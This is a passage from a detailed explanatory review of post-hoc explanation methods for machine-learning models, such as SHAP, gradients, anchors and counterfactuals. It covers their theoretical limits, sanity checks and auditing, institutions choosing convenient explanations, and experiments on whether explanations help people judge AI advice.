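and will never raise a false alarm. The idea is that a score with a limited slope needs room to rise and fall. A bump of height ε must be about 2ε/L wide, so random values will often land on it. If L is 1, the range is 0.05 and the auditor cares about changes of 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries find the effect 92% of the time.

The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. By one estimate, about 20,000 runs would find an effect of this size more than 90% of the time for ten inputs. By the same reasoning, twenty inputs would take about 200 million. The method also requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change. Without one, a bump could be too narrow for any fixed number of runs to find reliably.

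### Narrowing the possibilities

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, built a more general theory around limits of this kind. It covers anchors and counterfactuals as well as gradients and SHAP. Imagine that the applicant knows what kind of model the bank uses, but not which one:

1. She starts with every model of that kind, such as all decision trees.
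2. She learns her score, 0.3, and crosses out every model that would have given her a different one. The models that remain form the set F_predict.
3. She receives an explanation and crosses out every model that it doesn't fit. The models that remain form the set F_explain.
4. She picks n other applicants at random, and works out which combinations of scores the models in each set could give them.

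The explanation is informative if, for at least some samples of applicants, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. In symbols, where S is the sample and ⊊ means "is part of, but not all of":

Pr [ F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ] > 0

If the two sets allow the same combinations for practically every sample of any size, the explanation is uninformative. It doesn't let her conclude anything for certain about how the bank would treat those people that she couldn't already conclude from her own score.

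An explanation can be faithful and still fail this test. The statement "your score was 0.3" matches the model, but she already knew her score. An explanation can also fail even if it rules out some models. If the model is a decision tree, the slope at her income is almost certainly zero. Knowing this rules out trees with a step at exactly £30,000, but a tree with a step a fraction of a penny lower could give everyone in the sample the same scores.

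### A straight line and a wiggly one

Suppose again that the score depends only on income, and that the bank reports a slope of +0.01 per £1,000. If the applicant knows that the model is a straight line, her score and the slope settle everything. With an income of x thousand pounds, the score is

0.3 + 0.01 × (x − 30)

so £45,000 would give her 0.45, and she would need £60,000 to reach 0.6.

Now suppose she knows only that the model stays within 0.002 of some straight line. The formula might then be

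0.3 + 0.01 × (x − 30) − 0.001 × sin(20 × (x − 30))

The last term adds a ripple that repeats about every £314 and never moves the score by more than 0.001. But at £30,000 the ripple has a slope of −0.001 × 20 = −0.02, which makes the total slope −0.01. The bank would correctly report that her score falls as her income rises, even though an income of £45,000 would still give her a score of about 0.45. A faster ripple could produce any slope.

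Günther and colleagues prove that slopes are informative for straight lines but not for lines with tiny wiggles. For the second result, they alter a model in a very small region around the applicant, which lets them give it any slope at that point without changing the score of anyone in the sample.

LIME would do better on this example. If it fitted its formula over several thousand pounds of income, the ripples would average out and the slope would be close to +0.01. But ripples wider than LIME's neighbourhood would not average out in this way.

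### Results for four methods

The same pattern holds for more realistic models. Here "smooth" means the model has a slope everywhere, and "steepness" is the size of that slope.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on steepness | Smooth functions with limits on steepness and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
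| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth, smooth functions | Trees of limited depth, and functions of limited steepness if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth, smooth functions |

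Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative because each describes the model's decisions across a whole region. If no smaller change would have got the applicant her loan, the model also refuses everyone closer to her than the counterfactual. Practical software rarely gives either guarantee. Anchor searches usually target a precision below 100%, such as 95%, and counterfactual searches stop at a nearby change without proving that it is the nearest.

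The proof for SHAP is less obvious, because SHAP draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. It keeps some of her figures and replaces the others. Her SHAP values therefore depend on only two things: the average score over all customers, and the scores of real or made-up people who share at least one of her exact figures. The theorem treats income and debt as continuous quantities, so randomly chosen applicants almost never share one. This leaves room to change their scores:

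1. Choose any scores for the sampled applicants.
2. Draw a tiny box around each of them, small enough to exclude everyone who shares a figure with her, and give everyone in the box the chosen score.
3. Restore the average by adjusting the scores in some other region that also excludes those people.

If the boxes contain 0.1% of customers and we raise those customers' scores by 0.5, the average rises by 0.0005. Lowering the scores of another 10% of customers by 0.005 restores the average. The applicant's score and SHAP values are unchanged, but the sampled applicants now have whatever scores we chose. A tree of unlimited depth can have as many boxes as this requires. A tree limited to five yes/no questions in a row has at most 32 final groups, so a large enough sample can use them all, leaving none to correct the average.

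The argument still holds if the bank explains its decisions to a million applicants instead of one. It also holds for additive models whose curves are deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each input's contribution to such a model exactly. SHAP's number for income gives only one point on the income curve. A bank with an additive model can avoid this problem by publishing the whole curve.

### What "uninformative" leaves out

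These results apply even if the bank is honest, computes its explanations exactly and presents them well. But Günther and colleagues use a demanding standard, counting an explanation as informative only if it rules out some combination of scores. The earlier anchor for applicants with low incomes and large debts had a precision of 97%. Most people would call that informative, but it fails the test because the exceptions could include any particular handful of applicants. Similarly, a million explanations may fit a very strange model, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the bank had that model. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning with probabilities to future research.

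The result for counterfactuals matters more in practice, because few people can hit a target exactly. If the bank says that £45,000 would have been enough, the applicant can't be sure that £46,000 would have been enough too, or that £45,000 would still be enough if she owed another £100. Counterfactuals also become less reliable for finding errors in the bank's data. If she already earns £46,000, she has good reason to suspect an error, but a jagged model might have refused her at that income too. The bank could remove this doubt by telling her what income it recorded.

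An explanation can also count as "informative" while conveying very little. A model that combines 400 trees, each five questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 2,000 questions deep. The theorem for trees of limited depth therefore applies to it, but the proof may need a sample large enough to use up 2²⁰⁰⁰ groups. Günther and colleagues say an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this isn't enough, and they haven't yet measured how much information an explanation contains. They do accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging.

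They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. This resembles Afroogh and colleagues' claim that a faithful explanation would be redundant, but "simple" here doesn't mean readable. A large neural network whose slopes are small and change slowly would meet the condition for gradient explanations, though nobody could read it. The theorems therefore don't imply that only interpretable models have informative explanations.

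### When a SHAP value of zero misleads

Making a model smoother does not fix every problem, as a small example in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows.

In a loan version of their example, the model uses two yes-or-no facts about an applicant, whether she has a guarantor and whether she owns her home. The outputs are shifted to lie between 0 and 1.

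| Guarantor | Home | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 |

Suppose an applicant has both a guarantor and a home. If each combination is equally common, the average score is 0.6. The guarantor adds 0.1 when SHAP counts it first and subtracts 0.1 when SHAP counts it second, so its SHAP value is zero. The home's value is +0.1. Yet losing the guarantor would change her score, while losing the home would not as long as she has a guarantor. SHAP has correctly divided the difference between her score and the average, but anyone who reads a zero value as "irrelevant" and a nonzero value as "relevant" will be wrong about both features. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the same problem occurs in models with limited steepness and in arbitrarily smooth models.

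Averaging SHAP values over many people doesn't by itself remove the problem. Scientists often average the sizes of each input's SHAP values and discard the inputs with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a model for data that lie on a ring. The model's output depends on one input whose SHAP value is zero for every real case, because SHAP also runs the model on made-up combinations away from the ring, and the outputs there cancel the real effect.

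They also found a remedy, in which the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, so that one person's income appears beside another's debt, and computes SHAP values for the shuffled cases. If the average size of an input's SHAP values is then close to zero, the analyst can safely drop that input. This holds however complex the model is, and also for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. The method could help a regulator who wants to know whether a model uses age at all, but it doesn't explain any one applicant's refusal.

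Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them across all cases can always match the model, stay the same after retraining and order all the inputs without ties. For example, retraining can produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on debt-to-income ratio, so any fixed order is wrong for one of them. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but equally useful inputs are then tied.

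### Guarantees that make explanations informative

A bank can make a slope informative by adding a guarantee about how quickly it changes. Günther and colleagues prove this for smooth models with limited steepness, for which the slope alone is uninformative. Suppose the bank reports a slope of +0.01 per £1,000 and guarantees that, within £5,000 of the applicant's income, the slope changes by no more than 0.002 for each £1,000. With her debts unchanged, her score at an income of x thousand pounds must then lie within

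0.001 × (x − 30)²

of the straight-line prediction. At £35,000 the straight line gives 0.35 and the margin is 0.025, so her score would be between 0.325 and 0.375. She can be sure that a £5,000 pay rise wouldn't get her the loan. The guarantee doesn't cover £45,000.

The bank could also build a guarantee into the model by training it so that the score never falls as income rises and never rises as debt rises. If £45,000 would have been enough, any higher income with the same debt or less would have been enough too. Common software for boosted trees can enforce such rules. The applicant can use the guarantee only if someone tells her about it.

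Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, developed an algorithm that uses sampling to certify how stable an explanation is, whichever attribution method produced it. Earlier certificates relied on heavily smoothed models and were often too conservative to be very useful. The new ones hold with a stated probability, which is weaker than certainty but probably enough for many decisions. The tests covered images and text, so they don't show how well the algorithm works on loan data.

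### Which kind of model a bank has

There is some evidence that training favours simple models. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that neural networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. Description length is central to algorithmic information theory, which *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses to study how far anyone can explain a complex model. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how finely a network divides its inputs into regions where its output has a constant slope. Its results suggest that training may make this division coarser, though its analysis of training is incomplete.

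But a function can be simple overall and still fluctuate near a particular applicant. Image classifiers can change their labels after alterations too small for people to see, which is a reason not to assume that trained networks are smooth. None of this evidence comes from lending models, so someone would have to measure how smooth those models are.

An auditor could take 1,000 random applications and compute a slope and a counterfactual for each. To test the slopes, the auditor would raise each applicant's income by £1,000 and then by £5,000, and compare the model's new scores with those the slope predicted. To test the counterfactuals, the auditor would try slightly higher incomes and slightly different debts, and count how many of these applications the model still approves. If the explanations passed these tests in all 1,000 cases, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.3%. The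 auditor couldn't rule out a narrow spike in the model's scores, but it would affect few people.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines two quantities that an audit could report for explanations that describe a region around the applicant, such as LIME and anchors. Local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the explanation's prediction differs from the model's. Local mass is the share of all cases that fall in the region, and when it is close to zero, a low local loss shows only that the explanation matches the model for very few cases.

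They prove that an auditor who sees only past decisions and their explanations needs more data as the regions get smaller. With many inputs, the regions can be tiny. Suppose a region covers the middle half of applicants on each of twenty unrelated inputs. It would contain only about one applicant in a million, so even a large bank might have no past cases to check the explanation against. An auditor who can run the model can create new cases inside the region, but these cases need to resemble real applicants, because a model may behave differently on combinations of figures that no real applicant has.

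## Whether explanations pass tests and can be trusted from an interested party

An auditor who can run the bank's model can check explanations one at a time. To test an explanation method before a bank uses it, researchers need cases where they already know something about the right answer. They can create some by scrambling a model or planting a clue in its training data. Even a method that passes these tests may mislead people if the company using it has a stake in the answer.

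### Scrambling the model

If a model changes, an explanation of it should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

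Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant discards negative gradients on the way back through the network and produces cleaner images. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after the scrambling, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label changed almost at once.

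Later researchers found that a good method can fail these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a reasonable map of a picture with only one object may mark that object whether or not the network has learned anything. They made pictures that combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Their evidence is mostly example maps from simple tasks, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never responds to the model.

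A useless method can also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two unrelated patterns of noise are never similar. They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top layers are scrambled, because the lower layers are still intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the scrambled network won't either. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at finding regions that affected the network's output, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

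Researchers still run the scrambling test, though the result can depend on how they measure similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps scored about 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures after scrambling, where 1 means no change, but only about 0.5 on a third. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out that third measure because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.051 for its own method and concludes that it depends on the model, but noise would also score close to zero. Sarpong and Commey call the 2018 tests necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld's results imply that the tests are necessary only for tasks where a trained and an untrained network should produce different maps.

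### Planting the answer

Planting a clue in the training data makes a more demanding test, because researchers can then check whether an explanation finds it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. They prepared the photographs in three versions:

- a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue
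- the same watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, which made it useless as a clue
- no watermarks

The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their ranking score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.92 when the watermark helped predict the animal, but 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs.

A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. In every group of networks, even those trained without watermarks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or useless in training explained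 only 2% or 3%. An edge detector also marked the watermark.

Some of this importance may be deserved. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had one, so the watermark affected their output. The maps' treatment of missing watermarks is harder to defend, because they gave the empty area only average importance even for networks that had learned to treat it as evidence for "cat". Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright, also made some methods give the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the networks were just as accurate. One likely reason is that these methods compare each pixel with a reference value, often zero, and a bright watermark is far from zero under the original code but close to it under the reversed one.

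This study casts doubt on a well-known success for post-hoc explanations, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps to help discover that a classifier relied on a watermark. For one of their methods, Clark and colleagues used the same settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the map might have marked it even if the classifier had ignored it. The experiments covered photographs, so they don't show how the methods perform on a loan application, which has no bright patches or sharp edges.

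### An input that carries no news

Planting an answer also requires a decision about what the right answer is, and researchers disagree about one kind of input. Suppose a laboratory machine measures a substance that stands at +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. On some days the machine reads 1 too high, and on others 1 too low. Staff therefore also measure a blank sample, which contains nothing from the patient and shows only that day's error. The best model subtracts the blank reading from the patient's:

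| Patient | True level | Machine error | Patient's reading | Blank reading | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ill) | +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| B (healthy) | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C (ill) | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D (healthy) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the blank reading alone doesn't help identify who is ill. But nobody could tell B from C without it, and the model is always right when it uses that reading.

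For a model that only adds and subtracts, the common version of SHAP gives each input

slope × (patient's value − average value)

The slopes are +1 for the patient's reading and −1 for the blank, and both averages are zero. SHAP therefore assigns 0 to Patient B's own reading and −1 to the blank, so it attributes her diagnosis entirely to a sample that contains nothing from her.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version of this problem and found that most of the methods they studied give weight to such an input. Like Haufe and colleagues, they regard this as an error, because they think an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. A scientist who trusted B's explanation might look for a link between blank samples and disease. Haufe and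 colleagues also warn that a large number for sex in a hiring model might mean that the model is removing the effect of sex from another input rather than favouring men or women.

Defenders reply that the explanation correctly reports what the model does. If B's blank had read −1 instead of +1, the model would have classified her as ill. Common faithfulness tests support them, since removing the blank makes the model perform worse. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. The paper compares two versions of SHAP on a model of loan defaults. One fills in missing inputs as if they were unrelated to the others, and the other takes the relations between inputs into account. Changing the inputs that the first version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk much more than changing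 those the second ranked highest. But in a simulation of a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version found more of those 40.

The second version wouldn't satisfy the critics either. For patient B, it assigns −0.5 to each reading, because neither reading alone shows whether she is ill but the two together do. Pattern, one of the repaired methods, assigns zero to the blank.

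The refused applicant should side with the defenders because she is asking about the model, while a medical researcher should side with the critics. The difference affects how to read the critics' benchmarks, which count any weight on an unrelated input as a mistake. Most methods did badly by this standard in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen corrected the weights from methods such as LIME in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). On a set of artificial images, the corrected weights contained fewer of these mistakes than those from rival methods. A bank that used such a correction might leave out of its explanation an input that changed the applicant's score.

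Benchmarks can also be too easy. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many of them avoid realistic correlations between an object and its background. Its own tests instead place simple block shapes on backgrounds with correlated pixels.

### When the explainer has a stake

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. The engineers want the most revealing explanation they can get, while the bank has reason to prefer one that gives the person nothing to challenge. They argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial situations, even if the bank never states anything false.

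The bank can choose the method, its settings and the data with which it compares the applicant, and different methods often disagree. To see how much the comparison data can matter, suppose the bank's model adds 0.01 to the score for each £1,000 of income and subtracts 0.02 for each £1,000 of debt. The applicant earns £30,000 and owes £20,000. The SHAP formula used for the blank sample then gives:

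| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | £44,000 | £17,000 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Customers in her region | £32,000 | £11,000 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

Both rows add up to −0.20, and both are correct. The bank could give her either her income or her debts as the main reason, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which group it should have used.

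With counterfactuals, too, the bank can choose which explanation to give. On a public dataset of German borrowers with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The bank can also choose among models that perform about equally well, and that choice affects which counterfactuals are available. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model of the German data also worked for a logistic regression. On breast-cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while an equally good model made of many trees had none.

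Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, only various summaries of what it does. A recipient therefore can't successfully object that an explanation isn't the true reason. An expert could rule out an absurd method, but couldn't show that one of two reasonable explanations is more correct. The applicant also deals with the bank only once, so the bank has less to lose from a poor explanation than a doctor or adviser who has to keep a patient's or client's trust.

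The argument is weaker for counterfactuals, because running the model can show that one is false, which gives good grounds for objecting. But that check doesn't reveal which of the other hundred counterfactuals the bank passed over. The experiments show how much freedom a company has, but not how often companies abuse it, and many may just use the default settings of popular software. Günther and colleagues cite several studies showing that providers can also deceive deliberately, by making explanations that hide what a model relies on.

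### Checking from outside

Refused applicants might try to catch a dishonest bank by pooling their decisions and explanations. If an anchor covers applicants with low incomes and large debts, anyone in that group who got a loan is evidence against it. But the smaller the region an explanation covers, the more past decisions an audit needs. In the worst case, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved, the number grows roughly in proportion to

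1 / λ

where λ is the share of all applicants in the smallest region that any of the explanations covers. An anchor that covers 5% of applicants is easy to check, since 1,000 applications would include about 50 that test it.

Sometimes an explanation can't be accurate unless it covers very few cases. In one example, the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. Each explanation uses a straight boundary to approximate the model in a region around a case on the outer sphere. With d inputs, any such explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. For 20 inputs, that maximum is about one case in 1.2 billion.

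Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. They accept that simple anchors can be audited when the data has few inputs, so their conclusion is too pessimistic for that case. Their theorems don't cover SHAP, because its explanations don't specify a region. SHAP is still no easier to check from past decisions, because a SHAP value doesn't imply a particular decision for any other applicant and so can't be contradicted by one.

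### Fixing the method or opening the model

A regulator could require each bank to register its explanation method, settings and comparison group before it makes any decisions, so that it could not pick whichever explanation suited it in a particular case. The bank could still register a method whose explanations rarely mention awkward inputs, or choose its model with the explanations in mind, so someone else should probably choose the method. The explanations would also need to answer a clear question.

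An auditor with access to the model, code and training data can check that the bank computed its explanations properly. For this, the bank would need to keep a copy of the exact model that made each decision. The rules for disclosing evidence determine whether an applicant can force the bank to hand this material over.

Bordt and colleagues think an auditor with this much access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats different groups. That is a good way to find discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the letter the applicant received was true. The auditor could also let her choose the question. If she asks whether she would have got the loan with half her debts, the bank can't choose the explanation method, and running the model once gives the answer.

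A regulator could fairly easily measure how much freedom a rule leaves a bank in explaining its refusals. It would take 1,000 refused applicants, compute their explanations under every combination of method, settings and comparison group that the rule allows, and count the applicants whose main reason changes. If a stricter rule cut that number from 400 to 20, the bank would have far less room to choose, though the explanations might all be wrong in the same way.

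Testing whether the remedies catch faults would require an experiment with a real conflict of interest. Researchers could plant faults in some models, such as a penalty for living in a particular district, and pay one set of teams to write explanations that attract no complaints. Other teams would look for the faults. Some would see only explanations that the first teams chose freely, some would see explanations from a fixed method, and some could run the model, with or without explanations. The researchers would also count false alarms on sound models. If teams that could run the model found as many faults without explanations as with them, Bordt and colleagues would be right that an auditor can ignore explanations.

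## Whether explanations help people judge AI decisions

Even an explanation that passes every technical test may not help the person who reads it. Suppose one of the bank's underwriters sees the model's recommendation on each application and then makes the final decision. An explanation is useful to him if it helps him accept the recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. It may also make him trust the model more or find it more pleasant to use, but neither shows that his decisions have improved.

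### Why a rise in accuracy can mislead

Suppose the model is right about 80 of every 100 applications, and the underwriter accepts 80% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. The bank then adds persuasive explanations, and he accepts 90%.

| His correct decisions | Accepts 80% | Accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
| When the model is wrong (20 cases) | 4 | 2 |
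| Total | 68 | 74 |

His accuracy rises by six points although he catches half as many errors, and it would have risen further if he had accepted all of the AI's advice. Researchers therefore also ask whether people and AI together are more accurate than either alone, a result they call complementary performance. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance.

In a discussion on the statistics blog she writes for, Hullman points out that accepting advice can be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong. If a loan underwriter correctly judges that the model is more likely to be right than he is, he should accept its recommendation, and a later default doesn't make that a mistake. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, likewise distinguish between judging reliance by its outcomes and judging it by the person's strategy. To test reliance fairly, researchers need to examine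 how people decide over many cases.

### The most an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions, and compare that with the largest possible improvement. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while not ordering one scores, say, 0.5.

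Imagine 100 patients, 40 of them ill. Someone who knows nothing else should biopsy nobody, for an average score of 0.50, because a biopsy for everyone would score 0.40. But suppose the X-rays and records separate 50 high-risk patients, 35 of them ill, from 50 low-risk patients, 5 of them ill. An ideal decision-maker would biopsy only the high-risk group:

(35 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.60

Real doctors use the same information less well. Say they see the AI's prediction and biopsy 30 high-risk patients (21 of them ill) and 10 low-risk patients (one ill), which scores 0.52. With an explanation, they biopsy 40 high-risk patients (28 ill) and no low-risk ones, which scores 0.58. Guo and colleagues would then calculate three values:

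| Value of the explanation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic: the most that case details can add | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Human-complementary: what the doctors were still missing | 0.60 − 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Behavioural: what the explanation achieved | 0.58 − 0.52 | 0.06 |

(Strictly, the 0.52 in the second row is the best score anyone could get from knowing only the doctors' decisions. Here the two are the same.)

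The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12 on real hospital data. On their own, LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example-based explanation contained much less information than that, so most of any benefit would have to come from helping doctors get more information from the X-ray itself.

This account assumes the person can see everything the model sees. An underwriter usually can, but a refused applicant can't see the bank's file, so a counterfactual explanation might tell her something new.

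### When people and AI are equally good

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but in almost all of them the AI was much more accurate than the people (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. In one experiment, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

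Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or phrases picked by an expert for the reviews, and a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, and earned bonuses that they couldn't get just by copying the AI.

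On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, higher than either alone. When LIME's highlights were added, they scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks, even when an expert had written them. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most people could recognise those mistakes unaided.

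On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert explanations that also argued the other side in doubtful cases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The group given explanations was not significantly more accurate.

The AI in these experiments was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. Current models do far better, so an untrained person could spot fewer of their mistakes on such questions. The results are better evidence about how people respond to explanations than about what people could achieve with today's AI.

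Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the review data and found that the explanations offered almost no information that people weren't already using. They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which LIME's highlights raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over the AI's prediction alone. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may have come from having any highlights at all, which could have made people more willing to follow an AI that was much more accurate than they were.

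### Readable models and strange apartments

Rudin expects people to catch more errors when they can read the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight, while others did not see the formula.

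People who were shown the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-fact black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers used this flaw to invent an apartment that the model priced far too high, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

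Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared.

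The participants were members of the public who had first seen the model minutes earlier, so the experiments don't show how a credit specialist would do after a year with a readable model. They do show that being able to predict a model's output is different from noticing when that output is wrong. They also suggest that asking people for their own judgment first and flagging unusual cases would help, and both are easy to apply.

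### Biased advice for clinicians

Clinicians have much more relevant knowledge. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2022 and 2023, as described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants reviewed the case histories, X-rays and test results of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

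Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and then up to six with it. The AI's advice came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six, and from a model with a deliberate bias for the other three, such as rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

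| Advice | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps seem to have reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it. The study therefore shows that clinicians can't count on heatmaps to undo the harm, but it doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless.

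The heatmaps did contain the clue. For the model that responded to age, they highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, and bone density falls as people get older. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. Even a faithful explanation can therefore fail to help a clinician who misunderstands either one.

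A smaller study had a similar result with specialists. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Because the three conditions came one after another, practice or looking again could also account for some of the improvement. Even so, the review rated only eight studies (15.7%), including this one, at low risk of bias.

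### What the reviews find

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. About half of the experiments included explanations, which on average did not significantly improve the decisions. This is strong evidence against assuming that an explanation will help, although explanations may improve decisions on some tasks and worsen them on others.

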